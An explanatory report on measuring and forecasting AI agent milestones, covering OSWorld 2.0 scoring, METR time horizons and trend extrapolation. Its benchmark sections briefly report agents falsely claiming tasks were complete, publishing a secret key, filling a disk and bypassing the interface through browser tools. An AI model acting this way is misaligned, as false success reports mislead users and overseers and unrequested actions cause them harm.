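GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 by partial score but clearly behind by binary accuracy, because it makes as much progress on tasks but finishes fewer of them. Binary accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who needs an expense claim paid. Opus 4.8 has a binary accuracy of 20.6%, so each task it finishes costs about $350 in attempts, excluding the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

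A good partial score can hide a useless result. In an example from Simular, a task required four vaccination bookings, and Opus 4.7 made three and then wrote a summary saying everything was booked. Simular sells a competing agent and has an interest in choosing such examples, but Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern. Agents usually failed because they dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, or submitted without checking, and rarely because of errors in clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

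Task length explains some of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. One booking site, for example, has a pop-up that drifts around the screen, so by the time the agent has seen the close button in a screenshot and decided to click it, the button has moved.

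Later models have scored much higher, but the published figures are partial scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), updated on 3 September, lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5. It doesn't give binary accuracy for any of them, and this can't be calculated from the partial score alone. If a model finishes a share $b$ of the tasks and averages $u$ on the rest, its partial score is $b + (1-b)u$. Opus 4.8 averaged about 43% on its unfinished tasks. If Fable 5.1 did the same, it finished about 61% of the tasks. If it averaged 70% on them, because it now comes close on nearly everything, it finished only about 26%. Progress since June has been fast either way, but the published scores don't show whether a milestone of "finishes half the tasks" has been met.

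News reports sometimes mix up the two scores. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that Simular's newer agent, Sai, had a 73% success rate and could therefore handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help. The article compares this with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yutori lists almost the same figure for that model, 62.7%, as a partial score, so Sai's 73% is very probably a partial score too.

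Scores again depend on the step limit and the scaffold. With 150 steps, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% and Opus 4.7 had 20.3%. With 500 steps, both scored about 49%. GPT-5.5 makes several tool calls in each step, while Opus made one per step in these runs, so GPT-5.5 could do much more work within the same limit.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that can run typed commands, an ability the main official runs mostly lack. The paper uses one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the agent, as the simulated user who answers the agent's questions, and in the evaluator. Models grade only about 12% of the total score, but using the same model as agent and grader is an obvious weakness. The official runs use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as simulated user and judge, which isn't entirely neutral when the agent is another Claude model.

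An end-state check can also miss things that would make a user very unhappy. One agent uploaded a project as asked but published a secret key along with it. Another filled the disk with audio files. In about a third of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by using the browser's programming tools to read data directly. Those attempts shouldn't count toward a milestone about operating a computer through its screen, even though an employer might not mind them.

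Two annotators completed every OSWorld 2.0 task from start to finish, so the tasks are possible. But they were checking the test, and their work doesn't measure how many tasks a specified group of people would finish on the first attempt. A "human-level on OSWorld 2.0" milestone should wait until that baseline exists. Until then, a fixed threshold such as 50% binary accuracy is easier to defend.

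### Office work in a browser

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reached a much more favorable verdict. The firm built 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models received only screenshots and could only click, type and navigate the browser. A program then checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. The firm tried several ways of making the tasks harder but found no fair way that still separated the top models.

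Although this average includes partial credit, it closely reflects how many tasks Opus finished, unlike the average on OSWorld 2.0. Opus lost points only on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. It completed the other 50 in full, so its binary accuracy is at least 96%.

Astra's score depended heavily on the tasks. It scored 98% on office work and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit in both. The office tasks come with a short brief and the files the model needs. In OSWorld 2.0, the information is spread over several programs, some of it is missing, and it changes halfway through. Operating office software on request can reasonably be called solved, but that would be too strong a claim about doing an office worker's job.

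The remaining errors are mostly misreadings of the screen, which accounted for 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Five of the models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of a problem. Trying again would fix only some of the errors, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items they got wrong every time. For the household budget, the agent will almost certainly reach the right cell, but the user should still check the number.

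The test comes close to the office rule proposed earlier. It bans scripts, an outside firm runs it, a program inspects the files, and an attempt by Terra costs about $0.17, far below the suggested limit of $5. But it lacks the comparison group of 50 office workers. So, strictly speaking, nobody has shown that the milestone has been reached, although it's hard to believe that the workers would beat 98%.

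Operating software through the screen is also expensive. When the same models could write code and had no browser, they scored 2 to 3 points higher, at about half the cost for Terra and a third for Opus. Many businesses will therefore let agents use code wherever they can, so a milestone that bans code measures an ability that matters mainly for software that agents can only operate through the screen.

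### A checklist for declaring a milestone reached

1. Find the rule, and check that somebody wrote it down before the result came out. If nobody did, give the date under each reasonable rule.
2. Check which version of the test the developer used and how many tasks it counted.
3. Find out whether the score is binary accuracy or a partial score. If the announcement doesn't say, compare its figures for other models with a list that does.
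4. Record the scaffold, the step limit, what counts as a step, the number of attempts, any access to code, and the cost.
5. Ask whether the system trained on the test's own tasks.
6. Look for the result on a verified list, and find out whether the maintainers ran the test or accepted the developer's records.
7. Read who the human participants were, what they already knew, and whether they took the same version under the same conditions.
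8. Compare the margin with the variation between runs and with the imprecision of the baseline. If it is smaller than either, wait for more runs or a higher score.
9. Have someone read a sample of the successful attempts, looking for forbidden shortcuts, damage along the way and false reports of success.
10. Declare the milestone reached, not reached or undetermined. If it is undetermined, name the missing fact that would settle it.

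Suppose the milestone is 50% binary accuracy at 500 steps with no typed commands, and a company announces that its agent scores 85% on OSWorld 2.0. If 85% is a partial score, we can't tell whether the agent has reached the milestone, and the company could settle it by publishing the number of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint. If 85% is binary accuracy but the agent could run typed commands, the result doesn't count under this rule, and the agent needs to be tested again without them.

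## Forecasting the date from a trend

Extending a trend is the simplest way to forecast when AI will reach a milestone. The forecaster chooses an indicator with repeated measurements and plots it on a scale where its past growth is roughly a straight line. They then fit a line, extend it to the milestone's threshold, and estimate how far off the resulting date could be. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but choosing the indicator and judging the uncertainty are much harder, and most disputes are about those two steps.

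### Scores that stop at 100%

A benchmark score can't follow a straight line forever, because it can't pass 100%. Scores tend to rise slowly while nearly every task is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest or faultiest tasks are left. The logistic curve has this S shape:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_m)}}, \qquad \ln\frac{s}{1-s} = b\,(t - t_m).$$

Here $t_m$ is the date when the score reaches 50%, and $b$ is the steepness. The second equation rearranges the first to show that the log-odds of the score, on the left side, rises linearly with time. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is almost twice as far as going from 50% to 60%.

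On OSWorld, the test of computer operation, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.0% in October 2024 with the larger step limit, and the best verified system scored 60.8% nine months later. The log-odds rose from −1.27 to 0.44, or about 0.19 a month. At that rate, scores would reach the human level of 72.36% (log-odds of 0.96) after another 2.8 months, in late October 2025.

AGI, Inc. announced 76.26% on 23 October, so the forecast from a line through two points was right to within days if any published claim counts. It was six months early if the milestone requires a verified result from one attempt without code, which came on 20 April 2026. The same line gives about 92% for June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 was scoring 83.5%. A straight line through the raw percentages would have given more than 105%, so the logistic curve was more accurate, though it still rose too fast. Forecasters can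 allow for faulty tasks by replacing the 1 in the numerator with a lower ceiling, but they can't estimate that ceiling well until scores have begun to level off.

### Quantities that keep doubling

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It has no upper limit, and so far it has grown exponentially, which means that it doubles in roughly equal periods. If the horizon is $h_0$ at date $t_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches $h^*$ at

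$$t^* = t_0 + d \log_2\!\left(\frac{h^*}{h_0}\right).$$

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the milestone is a working month of 167 hours. Reaching it takes $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ doublings, so the wait is about 12 months if $d$ is 3.6 months and about 24 months if $d$ is 7 months. METR, the organization that developed the measure, estimated the 7-month value for 2019 to 2025, and 3.6 months is its latest estimate.

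If $h_0$ is wrong by a factor of $k$, the date moves by $d \log_2 k$. A tenfold error moves it by only 12 months when $d$ is 3.6 months, or 23 months when $d$ is 7 months. An error in $d$ multiplies the whole wait, so it moves the date more when the threshold is further away.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

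1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
2. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
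3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $\ell$ is the human time for a task and $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 \ell)}}.$$

4. To get the trend, METR fits a straight line to $\log_2 h_{50}$ against the models' release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who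 knows the project would need less time.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, so it can fall when an agent improves on very hard tasks, as METR (2026) pointed out in a January note. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours and $\beta = 0.8$ has an 80% horizon of 90 minutes. If it starts to solve a few much longer tasks, its 50% horizon might rise to 8 hours while the curve flattens to $\beta = 0.5$, which lowers the 80% horizon to 70 minutes. This happens even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything, because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately.

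### Why estimates above 16 hours were unreliable

The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, and finding it requires tasks on both sides, including plenty that the agent fails. METR was running out of those by early 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 task suite had 228 tasks, 31 of them at least 8 hours long. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the others.

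Claude Opus 4.6 came out a month later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that it solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. Cotra gives the model a 12-hour horizon, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (the account given earlier put the upper end at 60). That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

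With so few hard tasks left, the estimates also depend more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

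Earlier estimates also had too few tasks near the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning work, in the range that mattered for the leading models of its time. Solving one or two more of them raised a model's horizon noticeably. AI companies train their models for this kind of work because it is commercially valuable, so the horizon could grow faster than ability in other areas even if no one tried to manipulate the chart.

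A very long task may really be a collection of shorter ones. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra argues that most month-long software projects are partly like this, because a team can divide them up. If AI agents could do the same, agents that were reliable on 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, and a 167-hour milestone would come sooner than the trend implies. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The definition of a 167-hour milestone should state whether it includes projects that a team could divide up.

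### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's results on a new set of tasks, some far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main figures: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

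With $h_0$ at 40 hours, a working month is now 2.1 doublings away. That takes 7.4 months if the doubling time $d$ is 3.6 months, and 14.4 months if it is 7. The trend uses release dates, so the count starts in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. The milestone then arrives in spring 2027 with the shorter doubling time or late 2027 with the longer one.

A forecaster starting from 16 hours in May 2026 would have predicted May 2027 with the short doubling time and spring 2028 with the long one. The new figures move the first forecast by a few weeks and the second by about five months, which suggests the short doubling time is closer to the current pace.

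METR also added tasks that require judgment and no program can check. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar." A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar." Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are too few to support a trend.

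The new tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but most of their human completion times are estimates. The figure of "a working week" for Astra is therefore less certain than the 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

### Checks on the doubling time

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January figures give three answers:

| Models included | Doubling time | Wait from 16 to 167 hours |
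|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

Fitting the trend from a later start date leaves fewer models, but they are more relevant. The latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the values in the last two rows.

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR introduced its January version, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the old and new horizons of seven systems on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021–1.390). If the new tasks multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope would be 1 and the doubling time would not change. With a slope of 1.206, a system whose horizon was twice as long as another's on the old tasks has a horizon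 $2^{1.206} \approx 2.3$ times as long on the new ones. This shortens a doubling time of 165 days to $165/1.206 \approx 137$ days, so most of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

Seven systems are too few to establish the size of this effect. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems. In METR's January figures, much of the stretch comes from two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell by 35% and 57%. A line through the five newer models has a slope close to 1, but those models span too narrow a range for this to be conclusive.

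A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises almost as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

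This could have made the trend look too fast while models were passing through the easy stretch, but growth didn't slow afterwards. From GPT-4 in March 2023 (3.5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes), the horizon doubled about every 5.7 months. From then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (320 minutes), it doubled about every 3.7 months. These rates are rough because they are calculated only from endpoints, but the easy stretch evidently didn't cause the acceleration since 2025.

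The human times are another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, times based on very few people, and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but including failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

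The doubling time stays the same because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, recent horizons are too low, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

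None of these checks shows that the trend will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable models fit the January data about equally well and give very different forecasts. The choice of model matters more for more distant milestones. Suppose the time horizon starts at 40 hours, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more. The horizon would then reach a working month in 7.0, 7.4 or 7.8 months, and a working year of 2,000 hours in 16, 20 or 26 months.

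### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though they start from different levels.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the real-world horizon comes to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

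If that gap stays constant, everyday work at OpenAI would reach any given horizon about 18 months after the benchmark, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. In that case, the benchmark's doubling time can't be used to forecast everyday work.

Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate. The comparison also uses extrapolated horizons and the 80% level, where METR's curve is least dependable. The tasks that employees give to AI may also get harder as the AI improves. Still, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on tasks like METR's, so a forecaster whose milestone concerns ordinary jobs should at least add a delay to the date the trend gives.

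### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A trend on a single benchmark is useful for perhaps two years, between the first scores above zero and saturation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale, so the trend can continue when a new test replaces an old one.

It uses item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who took different papers. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

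$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Scores from models run on both an easy and a hard test show how much harder the hard one is, which allows comparison of models run on only one of them. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose two hypothetical tests have difficulties of 140 and 160, and both have a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 166 should score 93% and 65%. The stronger model has nearly saturated the easier test, but the harder one can still measure progress.

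When two tests are joined, the choice of scale affects how fast progress appears. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the slope between them is 0.976, so moving to MMLU-Pro looks like a roughly constant shift in scores. The slope is 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. Depending on the scale, scores across the same six models therefore rise at about the same rate on both tests or almost twice as fast on MMLU-Pro. Log-odds are a natural choice for percentages, but that doesn't prove they are the right scale.

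The index assumes a general factor, a single underlying ability that accounts for a model's scores on every test. This is a reasonable approximation because models that do well on one test usually do well on others, but it hides differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate scores:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
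|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time. Using the overall index to predict which model would reach a software milestone first would have given the wrong answer.

A high index score doesn't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead the index.

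The index can also show a change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's contribution to research.

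If so, a line fitted to the whole period since 2024 is too shallow, and even one fitted to the past year will be too shallow if AI's contribution keeps growing. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A cautious forecaster could make one forecast at the old pace and another at the new pace, and state the weight given to each.

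### A two-step forecast and its outcome

Forecasters can also use an index or rating to forecast in two steps, first predicting this general measure of ability from the date, and then using it to predict the score on a particular test. This helps when few models have scores on that test but many have a general rating.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six forecasting methods by testing how well each predicted known results for 38 models. For their main forecast, they extended the trend in the top models' Elo ratings, then used a logistic curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. The Elo ratings come from people choosing the better of two anonymous answers. One of the benchmarks they forecast was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects.

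In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the beginning of 2026, ordinary agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. The paper warned that these forecasts might be too low, because its method did not account for improvements from models reasoning for longer.

The forecast of 87% for the best agents turned out somewhat too high. The top score was about 75% in August 2025, according to a comment under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. That was six points below the forecast. At the pace between those two results, measured in log-odds, reaching 87% would have taken almost five more months.

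The forecast for ordinary agents was much too low. By the end of 2025, leading models were solving more than 70% of the problems in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between light and heavy elicitation, but it was about 10. The gap was probably smaller because companies had begun training models to work as agents, so the models needed less help from the software around them. The trend was fitted to earlier models, so it could not account for this change.

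The faster trend in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress published in April 2025, did worse on the same test. As the commenter Aaron Staley noted in the same thread, it required 85% by the end of August, 10 points above the actual figure. Pimpale and colleagues were closer, and their forecast for the best agents would have been useful to anyone who allowed for an error of several months.

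### Turning the line into a probability

A dated forecast should include enough information for others to see where it might fail. Costa tried to build one from public records but found too few measurements to combine, because only seven of 62 systems had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. No open-weight system (one whose trained model anyone can download) had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. A forecast of time horizons based on computing power therefore depends on seven systems that aren't a representative sample.

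METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's records. They share tasks and methods, so a fault in the tasks could affect all of them. Costa's recommendations, applied to the 167-hour milestone, come to something like this:

- **Target:** a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours on software tasks, for a publicly available model.
- **Test:** METR's November 2026 tasks, with a rule for converting the result if METR changes them.
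- **Conditions:** the scaffold, tools, grader and computing budget.
- **Data:** which models the trend includes, and which are missing.
- **Sources:** whether anyone other than METR has measured the same thing.
- **Past performance:** how well the same method would have predicted earlier results, using only what was known at the time.

The next step is to vary the assumptions. The dates below all start from Astra's release in September 2026:

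| Assumption | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 7 months | Spring 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 14 months | Late 2027 |
| Human times wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 3 or 12 months | December 2026 or late summer 2027 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 16 months | Early 2028 |
| 80% success on work like that of OpenAI's staff | 34 months | Mid-2029 |

The fourth row assumes that Astra's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon as GPT-5's was (25 minutes against 2 hours and 17 minutes). The last row adds Naam's 33-fold gap and assumes it stays constant. Both are rough, but changing the milestone's definition moves the date much further than any of the statistical errors do.

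For a single milestone, the forecaster can then turn the errors into a probability. Suppose the starting horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2.3 and the doubling time by one month, and treat each as one standard deviation. The first error is worth $3.6 \times \log_2 2.3 \approx 4.3$ months, and the second is worth $2.06 \times 1 \approx 2.1$ months. If they are independent, the combined standard deviation is

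$$\sqrt{4.3^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 4.8 \text{ months}.$$

The end of June 2027 is about 9.5 months after Astra's release, or 0.44 standard deviations later than the central estimate of 7.4 months. A normal distribution gives a 67% chance of reaching the milestone by then. This is probably too confident, since the calculation assumes the trend stays exponential.

The resolution criteria determine which errors belong in this sum. If the question is about true human working time, all the uncertainty in the starting horizon counts. If it resolves on METR's published estimate, an error that multiplies all of METR's horizons by the same factor cancels out, because the starting point and the threshold are in the same units. But then the forecaster has to consider whether METR will publish an estimate in time. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it doesn't test every model.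 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still missing from its chart when it added Mythos Preview in May 2026.

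## Estimating a combined ability from its parts

A trend needs past scores, and a new combined ability has none. The forecaster may still have good measurements of its component abilities, and the simplest way to use them is to multiply. If a task needs $n$ successes, and succeeding at one part doesn't change the chance of succeeding at another, the success rate for the whole task is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

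Suppose an agent reads the screen correctly on 95% of tasks, makes a workable plan on 80% and carries out its actions correctly on 98%. It should complete $0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.98 \approx 74\%$ of tasks. Raising the action rate to 100% would increase this only to 76%, while raising the planning rate to 90% would increase it to 84%.

For $n$ equally difficult steps, the product is $p^n$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it would complete 73% of the 318-step tasks.

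Multiplication is exact if each number is the chance of completing a part after completing all the earlier parts:

$$P = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2) \times \cdots$$

Forecasters rarely have those numbers. They have scores from tests of each part in isolation, and the more these scores differ from those numbers, the less accurate the estimate is.

### A rough check on OSWorld

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. If a typical task there takes about 30 calls to the model, each call succeeds with probability $0.835^{1/30} \approx 0.994$. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take an agent about 318 steps on average, and multiplying that probability across 318 steps gives a predicted success rate of about 15%, compared with the 20.6% of tasks that Opus 4.8 completed.

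That is surprisingly close for tasks ten times as long, but this is partly luck. The 30 calls are an assumption, and the prediction would be 6% with 20 calls or 24% with 40. The 318 steps are the average for the older Opus 4.7. Task lengths also vary, which raises the average success rate. If half the tasks took 100 steps and half took 536, the average would still be 318, but the rule would predict 29%. A step in a long expense claim, with messages arriving halfway through, may also be harder than a step in formatting a document.

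*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test by joining existing OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two, three or four. The best of four models completed 31% of the chains. If a model could do 75% of the single tasks, the rule would predict success on 56% of the two-task chains, 42% of the three-task chains and 32% of the four-task chains, or about 43% overall. The 75% is again an assumption, because the researchers didn't measure how often models completed the chained tasks individually.

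Three of the four models also completed more chains when given the tasks one at a time instead of all in one prompt. The tasks were the same, so multiplying their success rates would have given the same prediction for both formats.

### Agents with a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

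$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where the half-life $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether we treat an hour of work as one task or as six ten-minute ones.

The model also converts the horizon at one level of reliability into the horizon at another. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

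Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise. GPT-5's ratio, from the figures given earlier, is 0.18, which is a worse fit. The human results fit even less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

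Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since abandoned the constant risk. More flexible curves had suggested that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But Zhao proves that such curves can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks looks the same. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 8 hours and half have one of 30 minutes:

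| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average | Half-life model fitted at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 1% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than the fitted model predicts, even though no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. A forecast that uses a half-life estimated from short tasks can therefore greatly underestimate success on a varied set of long ones.

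### The same steps inside a longer task

Any estimate built from short tests assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps alone. Zhao tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple calculations in which each step uses the previous result. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step and a 48-step version, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version, but in only 573 (72%) of the long one. For a second model, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was about 32 percentage points.

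Qwen3-8B seems to have done worse mainly because the prompt contained longer lists of numbers. The request for more results seems to have had little effect. The model also did worse in the second half of a long chain than in the first. Squaring its success rate on the first half would have overestimated its success on the whole chain by about 50 percentage points. For the second model, the overestimate was about 13 points.

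These models were small and the task was artificial, and a good scaffold can keep irrelevant material away from an agent. Even so, an estimate that multiplies the parts' success rates should use rates measured within a task of the intended length.

### Recovery, shared causes and hard steps

Agents can also do much better than the product of their per-step success rates, because they can repair many of their mistakes. If an agent gets a step right with probability $p$ and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of getting past the step is $p + (1-p)r$. With $p = 0.99$ over 318 steps, repairing half of all mistakes raises the success rate from 4% to 20%, and repairing 90% raises it to 73%.

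*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this from a benchmark of 305 computer tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, about 9.2 per task. An agent has to complete each subgoal before going on to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol judges every step of an attempt. It agreed with human annotators 94% of the time on whether a subgoal was complete, and two humans agreed with each other about 96% of the time.

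Claude Opus 5 took an average of 76 steps per task, and 86.5% of the steps aimed at a feasible subgoal made progress toward it. If every unproductive step ended the attempt, Opus 5 would finish about one task in 60,000, but it finished 75.7% of tasks. An unproductive step usually just takes extra time, so an estimate for the whole task should multiply the chances of avoiding a mistake that the agent never repairs.

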